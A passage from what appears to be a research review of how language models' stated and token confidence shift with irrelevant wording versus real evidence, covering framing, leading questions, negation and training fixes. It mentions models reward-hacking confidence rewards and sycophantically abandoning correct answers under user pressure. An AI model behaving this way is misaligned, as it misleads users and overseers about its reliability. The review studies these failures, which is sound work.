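| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| A predictor that sees only the question | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Stated confidence has excellent scores in the first two columns, but so does a predictor that never sees the answer. On PopQA, the models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 61 points, as happens when a model is sure of nearly everything and often wrong. The middle rows aren't impressive either, since a random score had a sensitivity of 0.18 in Xia and colleagues' simulation.

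The rewordings were also very mild. They changed only the instruction, not the question, and the comparison excluded every case in which a new instruction produced a different answer. An instruction like "provide an answer to the question" gives no information about the answer, so any change in confidence would have been an error, but there was hardly any.

Changing how the prompt asks for a probability has a bigger effect. *Hearsay or Fact?* collected stated probabilities for everyday inferences, such as from wet ground to rain, in 15 set-ups that included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt asked for either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which were then averaged. The number of estimates requested is not evidence about whether it rained, but the averaged answers were at the very ends of the scale less often than the single ones in every set-up, by 6.5 to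 39.1 percentage points.

The same experiment included a rewording that *should* matter. Some prompts introduced a new fact as something "you learned", and others as something "someone said", which is weaker evidence. New facts moved the models' probabilities by 16 to 29 points in the right direction on average. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the fact was hearsay. Some reduction is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be for these examples.

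### Changing the text before a fixed answer

Kim and Kang changed only the text before an answer when measuring its token confidence, and kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grading fixed. In one condition the answer followed the bare question, and in another it followed the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. They tested all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets.

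| | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence appears better than token probabilities at picking out right answers when the probabilities are read after the bare question, but worse when they are read after the original prompt. On average, the two kinds of confidence differed in calibration error by 0.304 after the bare question, and the change of text shifted that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189.

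Most of the shift came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess reversed the comparison, whereas moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's turn to the start of the model's barely changed it. The likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence, so "1906" is an improbable way to *begin* the reply, however sure the model is of the date. Token probabilities are probabilities of words, and an instruction to be brief is evidence about which words come next. The shift therefore doesn't show that the models' credences moved, and token confidence is a poor stand-in for credence unless the prompt stays the same.

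Stated confidence did change in a side experiment, in which Kim and Kang supplied answers and asked the models how likely each was to be right. When a trivia answer had several accepted spellings, the models gave the standard spelling 11.4 points more confidence than an alternative, about twice the 5.6-point gap between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The standard spelling matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative, so the models may sometimes have failed to recognise the alternative as the same answer.

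### Shakespeare and self-confidence

Unrelated text can change how a model rates its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took maths solutions by Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in each partial solution. They then asked again about the same partial solutions with different text in front of the problems. The table gives the share of solutions that received the highest possible confidence.

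| Where the solution came from | Problem alone | 128 tokens of Shakespeare first | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare first | Unrelated earlier problems first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

The solutions in the bottom row were different and contained fewer checks, so differences down a column may be sensible. Differences along a row are errors, because the reasoning is the same and a play contains no information about whether an equation is right.

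If anything, the extra text should have lowered the models' confidence. In other tests with Olympiad problems, putting Shakespeare before the problem lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8% and gpt-oss-120b's from 73.8% to 64.0%. The models also reasoned for far less time, mostly because they did less checking after reaching a first answer. When Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue the same truncated reasoning for 64 tokens, it signaled that it was finished 21% of the time without the extra text and 46% of the time with it.

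The confidence figures come mainly from this one model, and the share of top scores doesn't show how far the average moved. But the direction matches the earlier finding that an irrelevant remark about a toaster raised models' stated confidence. This is the clearest case of context changing confidence when it shouldn't, because no plausible speaker could have meant anything by the change.

### A claim and its negation

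Another way to reword a question is to negate it. A model's probabilities of "yes" to "Is it X?" and to "Is it not X?" should add up to 100%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 broke rules of this kind in much the same ways as people do. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran a larger test on two newer systems. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model, which they ran with its reasoning mode switched off, and Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

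The experiment used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, only one of which was correct. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. Every question went into a separate request.

| | Average distance from 100% | Average sum | Claim and negation both above or both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 105% | 7% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 12.2 points | 105% | 12% |
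| Qwen, token probability of "yes" | 29.3 points | 74% | 42% |

Jev's errors were about five times as large as its variation between repeated requests would produce. The questions themselves might have given the models some evidence. Someone who asks "Is it true that the label is not X?" may suspect that it isn't, and a listener who treats every question as such a hint will slightly overrate both X and not X. That could explain why the two probabilities would add up to 105%, but not 74%, unless people mostly ask about claims that are false.

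People have also judged complementary claims in this way. The Toronto medical students' average estimates of a patient's chances of surviving and of dying added up to 99%. Because this figure is the sum of two group averages, it corresponds to the average sum in the table, not the distance from 100%. By that measure, both systems' reported probabilities are slightly worse than the students' estimates, and Qwen's token probabilities are much worse.

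With three labels, Jev's probabilities added up to 114%. People show the same pattern. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes it to random error in recalling examples. Suppose someone estimates a probability *p* by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with probability *d*. The expected estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p).

Low probabilities come out too high and high ones too low. For a claim and its negation the two errors cancel, so the sum is still 1. For *n* exclusive possibilities that cover everything, the sum is

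1 + (n − 2)d.

A *d* of 0.14 gives Jev's 114%, but it also predicts that Jev's probabilities for "not X" should average 62%. They averaged about 67%, which is almost exactly the correct value. Jev overrated single labels without underrating their negations, so random misreading explains only part of its behaviour.

Li and colleagues also tested for unpacking, the tendency described in support theory for people to judge a description more probable when its parts are spelled out. They compared "not X" with "either Y or Z", and neither system gave the longer description a higher probability. This is a weaker test than the one on the Stanford doctors, whose longer list may have reminded them of possibilities they had forgotten. Every question to the models began with definitions of all three labels, so the longer description mentioned no possibility that the question hadn't already included.

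### Two routes to one probability

The newest models do well on these simple sums. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models current in October 2026. For each model, the typical sum of probabilities that should add up to 1 was between 0.98 and 1.02.

Potash then tried a harder check. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each has a track record. From the numbers given, one newspaper has a probability of 0.258 of being a careful source. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

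0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for the overall probability and for each of the pieces in separate conversations, then compared the model's direct answer with the overall probability implied by its answers for the pieces. Some problems came in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". The table gives the results in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

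| Model | Average gap between the two routes | Variation of the gap across wordings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

For the top two models, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points on the probability scale. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gap mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers to several wordings would shrink it. Gemini's gap varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would remove only part of it.

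The last column mixes the effect of wording with ordinary variation between runs, because Potash asked each wording only once. It also combines the movements of several probabilities, because the gap depends on all of them.

The gap depended heavily on the problem. In the simplest problems that gave every number, it averaged at most 0.055 for any model. In the hardest group, which used phrases such as "almost always correct" for reliability and involved chains of linked claims, it ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For every model, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth on problems with larger gaps.

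### Gains, losses and advice

The effect of wording is easier to see when models give advice, but it is harder to judge whether the advice should change. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical treatments, investments, careers and legal claims. Each scenario came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, stated either directly or as the equivalent chance of failure. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action, and rated its risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5. The prompt already stated the probability, so the models were not asked for one.

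The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. The average risk rating rose by 0.285 points under the failure wording. It rose most, by 0.535, when success was least likely, and by only 0.109 when the chance of success was 80%.

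Unlike Potash, Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of wording with ordinary variation between runs. They gave three of the models 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style, three times per wording. Two runs disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it differed, so wording clearly had an effect beyond ordinary variation. The risk rating rose by 0.363 in this smaller test.

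The models' confidence ratings also rose under the failure wording, by 0.352 points. This isn't by itself a violation of invariance, because the models were often rating a different recommendation, and confidence in a firm "no" isn't comparable to confidence in "uncertain". Three people who read a sample of the replies without knowing which wording had produced them found the failure versions more alarming and more directive, but not noticeably more certain.

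Information leakage is a serious objection here, even though the wording can't leak the chance of success, which both versions state. The risk scale had no fixed points, so a model had to decide what counted as risky compared with similar decisions, and a speaker's choice of frame can inform that comparison. A user who writes "a 40% chance of not achieving it" may also be more worried about failure than one who writes "a 60% chance of achieving it", and good advice depends on what the user cares about.

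The scenarios also have no right answers, because most of them don't specify what the user values. As McKenzie and colleagues argued about people, an agent without a complete ranking of its options can choose differently under two frames without choosing worse under either. The fact that 98% of the changes involved the answer "uncertain" is consistent with this. Still, two people in the same position would get different advice without knowing why. The results can't be compared with those from the disease problem, which asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble and didn't let them say they were unsure.

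### Leading questions

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models real-life questions from law, finance and medicine, asked which category or diagnosis applied, and measured their answers. In one question, a user wanted to know whom to name in a small claims case against a shop chain whose local branch had closed. Experts had classified this as a question about courts. The prompts added a leading question ("Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?"), sometimes with a reason for the suggested category, such as the user's dissatisfaction with a closed store.

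In the multiple-choice version, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time after a neutral question. They did better when the question named the right option and usually did worse when it named a wrong one. Their accuracy averaged over all the wordings was between 48% and 60%, but no model answered more than 35% of the cases correctly under every wording. In the yes-or-no version, no model answered any case correctly under every wording.

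That zero is less bad than it sounds, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all 63 right in only about half the cases. These models averaged 52% to 61%, where always saying "yes" would score about 50%, so they were close to guessing and could not be expected to answer consistently.

Unlike the Shakespeare text, a leading question can be evidence, as can naming a year in a question about the tunnel. Suppose a model gives "courts" 60% and divides the other 40% equally among three wrong options, so that "consumer" gets 13.3%. If users name the right option 60% of the time and each wrong one 13.3% of the time, they are as accurate as the model. When a user suggests "consumer", the model should then give "courts" and "consumer" equal probability. So a weak model has good reason to be swayed by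 a user who is no more accurate than it is. The experimenters systematically named every wrong option, so the hint carried no information about the answer, but the models had no way to detect that.

### A vote in two wordings

The largest effect comes from a study of choices, Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary election where people who choose A always survive and people who choose B die unless B wins a majority. One prompt presented these rules from the voter's point of view, starting with the guarantee that choosing A means survival. The other presented them from the group's point of view, with the guarantee that everyone would survive if B won. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

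Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as logically equivalent, but readers of the second have to infer that those who choose A will survive if A wins. More importantly, the right choice depends on how other people will vote. If everyone reads the same text, a text that makes B sound attractive is evidence that many people will choose B. The results support this, since choosing B would have been fatal under the first wording and safe under the second. An agent that cares about other people and expects them to react to the wording can therefore rationally react to it too.

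So the 64-point difference shows how far a prompt can steer many copies of a model that can't communicate with each other, but it doesn't establish that the models were irrational or measure how sure they were of any fact. The effect varied widely between model families. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%.

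### When the answer is in the text

The objection from information leakage is weakest when the answer follows from what the prompt states. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 comparisons between two people for *More or Less Wrong*. In an invented example of the same kind, Ana cleans for 30 minutes on six days and Ben cleans for 45 minutes on four. Both spend 180 minutes, so the answer is "equal". Some prompts used a neutral question, some used a question about whether one person had spent "more", "less" or an "equal" amount, and some began with a remark that one of them often spends more.

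The question "Did Ben spend more?" might hint that he did, but the hint should barely change a model's confidence once it has worked out the totals. If the model is 99.9% sure that the totals are equal, its odds are 999 to 1. Even if people were three times as likely to say "more" when Ben had spent more as when the totals were equal, the odds would only drop to 333 to 1, which is still 99.7%. Under the conditional-independence test, the wording adds almost no information about the answer once the numbers in the prompt are taken into account.

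The models' answers still shifted toward the word used in the prompt. Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. With a neutral question, the rate for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B, so the models already leaned toward "more". Putting "more" in the prompt usually raised this rate, and putting "less" in the prompt raised the rate of wrong "less" answers. Models rarely answered "equal" by mistake when the question was neutral, but the rate reached 94% when the prompt contained "equal".

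These models had to answer in one word, so they couldn't write out the calculation. A model that hasn't done the calculation could perhaps treat the cue as a hint, but that is a weak justification when the calculation takes one line. Letting the models explain their reasoning first reduced the effect, more so in free text than in a fixed format. This fits Potash's results, in which models that could reason gave nearly consistent probabilities whenever a simple problem supplied all the numbers.

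### Do newer and larger models do better?

Larger models usually resist leading wording better. In the comparison problems, the two largest models went wrong in any one direction at most 55% of the time, except when a remark in the prompt suggested that the amounts were equal. Smaller models often did so more than 90% of the time. Framing QA compares models more closely, by testing small and large models of the same family. The figures below are for multiple-choice questions that named an option without giving a reason.

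| Model | Right when the question named the right option | Right when it named a wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 points |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

The larger models were less swayed by users' suggestions, whether wrong or right. All nine models had similar accuracy after neutral questions, so the larger ones were giving the suggestions less weight rather than simply being better informed. Whether 6 points is the right weight depends on how reliable users are, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

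Newer models aren't consistently steadier when giving advice. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation with the wording in 63% of cases, GPT-4.1-mini in 29% and the later GPT-5 in 33%. The ranking of models also differs between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main test (23% against 33%), but more often in the smaller test with conversational prompts (32% against 14%).

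The evidence is mixed on whether larger models' confidence is more consistent. Xia and colleagues found only a mild improvement with size, and not for every kind of score. Kim and Kang found a shift in token confidence that persisted in models with up to 72 billion parameters. But Li and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to almost exactly 1, and in Potash's test Claude Opus 5.5 was about three times as coherent as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

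Longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and was no more coherent. When a model happened to reason longer about one wording of a problem than another, its probabilities were no more coherent.

A direct test on the leading models is still hard to find. Such a test would ask for the probability of the same factual claim in several natural paraphrases, repeating each one often enough to separate the effect of wording from chance. Potash's comparison of three wordings comes closest, but it varies how the prompt asks for the probability while keeping the description of the event the same.

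## How can a test tell the two kinds of sensitivity apart, and can training change them?

Asking about one claim in several paraphrases can show whether a model's confidence depends on the wording. But a model that gives 80% confidence whatever it reads would also pass, so a test also needs changes that *should* alter the model's confidence. The following design uses the Simplon Tunnel as an example.

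1. Fix the question, the evidence and the answer. Every prompt asks how likely it is that the tunnel opened in 1906, so the model can't end up rating a different year.
2. Change one feature at a time. If an angry user also says "it was 1905", the result can't separate the anger from the objection.
3. Include a neutral text of the same length. If an insult lowers confidence by 6 points and an equally long sentence about the weather lowers it by 5, the insult itself explains only about 1 point.
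4. Run every prompt several times, including the original.
5. In one condition, tell the model that a coin decided which wording it would get.
6. Pair each change that shouldn't matter with one that should, such as the insult with a guidebook page that gives another year.

Repeated runs matter because chance can look like an effect of wording. Suppose a model's answers to one unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two single answers will then differ by 5.6 points on average, even if the wording has no effect. With ten runs of each version, the averages will differ by about 1.8 points.

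Telling the model that a coin flip chose the wording helps to explain a shift in its confidence. If the shift disappears, the model had been treating the wording as somebody's choice, which can be reasonable. If the shift remains, either something else caused it or the model didn't account for what the coin flip implies. Experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people often don't account for this either. The sentence about the coin flip has to accompany the original wording too, so that only the wording differs between the two prompts.

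### Four models in a two-by-two table

Suppose four models start with 80% confidence in 1906. They then read either an irrelevant remark about a toaster, which should leave their confidence at 80%, or a guidebook page that gives 1905. With the guidebook reliability assumed earlier, the page should lower their confidence to 17%.

| | Ignores the toaster | Reacts to the toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the guidebook | Model A: 79% after the remark, 20% after the page | Model B: 62% after the remark, 19% after the page |
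| Ignores the guidebook | Model C: 80% after the remark, 78% after the page | Model D: 61% after the remark, 79% after the page |

A test with only the toaster would rank C first, and one with only the guidebook would rank B first, so it takes both tests to pick out A.

Responding to the toaster adds 0.03 per prompt to B's Brier loss, while ignoring the guidebook adds 0.37 to C's. If every prompt contained one or the other, C would do better than B only if fewer than about 8% of them contained the guidebook page.

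Real models don't fit these cells exactly. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted most suggestions from both users and credible sources, which puts it nearer to B, while Claude Opus 5 adopted few from either, which puts it nearer to C. Those figures concern answers rather than confidence. Xia and colleagues similarly pair robustness with sensitivity, but their sensitivity measure compares different answers instead of different evidence.

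### Checking confidence against accuracy

This design assumes that the experimenter knows which changes are relevant. When that is unclear, the experimenter can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The model answers several hundred questions with known answers, both with and without the change, and generates a new answer each time. If its confidence and accuracy both fall by 10 points, the drop in confidence correctly predicted the drop in accuracy, whatever caused it.

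This accuracy test can give a different result from a consistency test. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, putting Shakespeare in front of Olympiad problems lowered one model's accuracy by about 7 points. A model that lowered its confidence by the same amount would pass the accuracy test but fail a consistency test. Both results would be right, because the tests concern different propositions. Shakespeare has no bearing on whether a *given* solution is correct, but it does affect how likely the model is to produce a correct one. Consistency is therefore the right standard when the prompt supplies the answer, but when the model has to find the answer, its confidence should match its accuracy.

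A harder case is a drop in confidence that improves calibration by luck. Suppose an overconfident model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 85% confidence, of which 70 are right. After an insult, it gives the same answers with 15 points less confidence, which happens to match its accuracy in both groups.

| | Before the insult | After the insult |
|---|---|---|
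| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Expected calibration error | 15 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.208 | 0.185 |

The insult improved the model's calibration, but by the consistency test the model was wrong to change its confidence, and here the consistency test is the better guide. The unchanged AUROC indicates that the insult only cancelled an existing bias. If the insult had prompted the model to recheck its work, its confidence should have fallen more for wrong answers than for right ones. Subtracting 15 points from every reported confidence would give the better calibration without the insult.

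### Training a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added remarks such as "I like answer A" to multiple-choice questions, always in favour of a wrong option. They trained five Google models in two ways. One method used the model's own answer to the plain question as the target for the question with the remark. The other trained the model to make its internal activity on the two prompts more similar.

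When users suggested a wrong answer to exam questions, Gemma 3 27B originally avoided that answer 68% of the time. Either method raised this to about 80% without reducing accuracy on plain questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86% to 89% with the first method and to 87% with the second. A model that ignored everything its users said would also have scored well on this test, and Irpan and colleagues warn that their training might make models ignore too much.

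In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of consistency training and tested them with right suggestions as well as wrong ones. They counted the training as selective if the models' tendency to follow right suggestions dropped at most half as much as their tendency to follow wrong ones. The tendency to follow right suggestions dropped 1.10 to 1.32 times as much in Gemma, and at least 1.24 times as much in Llama.

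This isn't surprising, since ignoring the suggestion always satisfies the training target. Ignoring suggestions was also reasonable given the data, because only 239 of the 1,213 training suggestions (20%) were right, while random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. A bare "I believe the answer is B" also looks the same whether or not B is right, so a model can choose which suggestions to follow only by using the partial information it already has about the question.

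Whether the training does harm therefore depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own, and training makes it 30 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong suggestion and 36 points less likely to follow a right one. If users are right 20% of the time, whether or not the model's own answer is right, training saves about 14 right answers and loses about 3. If users are right 70% of the time, it saves about 5 and loses about 10. The gains and losses are equal when users are right about 56% of the time.

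Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training selective by changing its targets. One version shifted the targets towards the suggestion, as Bayes' rule would if users were right 80% of the time. Another used the known answers, keeping right targets and correcting wrong ones when the suggestion was right. In Gemma, with the first version, the drop for right suggestions was still 1.45 times as large as the drop for wrong ones. With the second, it was 1.06 times. Both versions also protected less against wrong suggestions.

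The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared, which in training was always before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. The models also kept using the same internal route. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another, to their state without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. So the training seems to have weakened a general route for suggestions without teaching the models to distinguish reliable suggestions from unreliable ones.

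Both studies used small models that gave one-letter answers, and neither measured stated confidence. Rewarding right answers directly may be more promising. Gupta and colleagues report that another group did this with suggestions that were right half the time, and that its models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

### Pressure and evidence in the same test

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the paired design, using four open models. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. The researchers then trained the models to resist the pressure, to use the notes, or both. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B after training only to resist pressure.

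| Questions | Change in giving way to pressure | Change in correcting errors after a note |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (trivia) | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 |
| AQuA (maths) | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 |

The fact-checking row shows a severe loss of legitimate sensitivity, but the trivia row shows that this loss isn't inevitable. Across all four models, training against pressure achieved its aim in 12 of 16 pairings of model and question set, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those 12. Some of these trade-offs are mild. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama lost only 3 points, and only when the user presented the note as their own view.

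Training on both aims at once fixed the fact-checking result, where giving way to pressure fell by 26.4 points and use of the notes rose by 0.9. But the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 pairings. The test is also limited because every note supported the right answer, so a model that believed any note would have scored perfectly.

The trade-off may arise partly because the two behaviours share weights. Besides the 1,000 weights behind sycophantic answers, Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 that contributed most to following reliable sources. About a third of the weights were on both lists. Repeating the selection of sycophancy weights with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours are therefore related but far from identical, which leaves some room for training to separate them.

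### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training on a proper scoring rule doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which changes a model should ignore. It rewards any use of context that makes confidence more accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence *q*, and gave it the reward

C − (*q* − C)²,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the Brier score alone, the best report is the probability *p* that the answer is right, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

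Some proper scoring rules lack this advantage. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with 50% confidence would score −0.19 on average, which is worse than the score of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from two paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets.

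| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other sets, right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other sets, with the Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike the insult, which happened to improve only calibration, this training also improved discrimination. It probably encouraged legitimate sensitivity too, because the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so a model could get a higher reward by detecting that evidence was missing.

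These scores don't establish that the model's confidence is steady when only the wording changes. The training reduced the variation in confidence between chains of reasoning that reached the same answer, but the Brier score penalizes small inconsistencies only slightly. The result also depends on the training prompts. If users in the training data attach warnings mainly to hard questions, the model will learn to lower its confidence after a warning, and may keep doing so for a user who attaches one to every question.

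Other methods use the same principle. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence numbers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. The details of the reward matter, though, because a model can exploit the confidence reward instead of becoming better calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found cases of this reward hacking.

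### Editing the parts that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues traced inflated confidence to specific parts of two 3-billion-parameter models in *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026). They took wrong answers that a model had given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer in the transcript, and asked the model for its confidence again. Using cases where the swap sharply lowered confidence, they identified the components that accounted for the difference. The ten most important were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across question sets. When they reworded the request for confidence, six to eight of the ten stayed the same.

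They then subtracted a fraction of the average difference from these components whenever the model rated an answer. This greatly improved the calibration of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA.

| Fraction subtracted | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Between the last two rows, calibration improved but the Brier score got worse. Zhao and colleagues report no measure of discrimination, but the stronger edit probably made the confidence scores less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary statistical correction, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, reduced the calibration error to 0.008 without editing the model. Editing helped less on exam questions, where it reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.074.

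A control experiment with the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, suggests that the components raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself has given. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect", but he was a politician. Replacing wrong answers like this with the right one lowered confidence by an average of 8.5 on the paper's internal measure. Confidence fell by 7.7 when the replacement was another plausible wrong answer ("priest") and by 8.7 when it was an unrelated phrase ("board game"), so the components barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This fits the earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn.

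Reducing that bias is worthwhile. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the edited models still respond properly to a guidebook page or an expert's objection, so we don't know how the edits affect legitimate sensitivity.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, February 2026) describes a method that requires no training. The model answers a question, then rewrites the question in the opposite frame, for example changing "men are more rational than women" to "women are more emotional than men". It then writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly and revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

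Lim and colleagues tested eight models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and measured the gap in bias between answers to positively and negatively worded questions. DeFrame, in which a model revises its answer after seeing the opposite wording, reduced this gap by 92% on average and overall bias by 93%. The opposite wording wasn't always the main reason for the smaller gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a revision alone cut the gap on questions about race from 6.0 points to 1.0, and the full method cut it to 0.8. On questions about disability, the full method left a gap of 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 for revision alone.

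The paired frames aren't strictly equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional. That hardly matters on BBQ, because the study used only questions where the text doesn't say who did what, so the right answer is always "unknown". But a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. BBQ also has matching questions that give enough information to answer them. These would have tested legitimate sensitivity, but Lim and colleagues left them out. They also measured biased answers and decisions, not stated confidence.

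A simpler option is to ask for the probability under several wordings and average the results. If a model's confidence varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, averaging four independent wordings reduces this to 4 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the wordings share, as with Gemini in Potash's experiment.

Averaging can also dilute evidence. In an earlier example, a user who asked "Did the tunnel open in 1906?" gave the model a reason to move from 80% to 92%. If three of the four rewordings leave out the year, the average will be only 83%. The rewordings therefore have to keep every name, date and claim in the user's message.

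The same condition applies to rewriting a prompt in neutral form before the model sees it. A rewriter can safely remove the toaster, the insults and the praise. But if it also turns "My guidebook says 1905, are you sure?" into "When did the tunnel open?", it deletes the best evidence in the conversation. A developer could check for this by running the paired test on the rewriter and model together. Rewriting should remove the toaster's effect on the model's confidence without weakening the guidebook's.

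Neutral rewriting would also allow the stakes to be handled separately. One prompt would contain the question and everything anyone has said about the date, and would ask only for a probability. The price of the mason's stone would be used outside the model, to set the threshold for answering. This loses a little information when warnings are a sign that a question is hard. In the earlier example, hiding the warning would leave the model at 80% instead of 73%.
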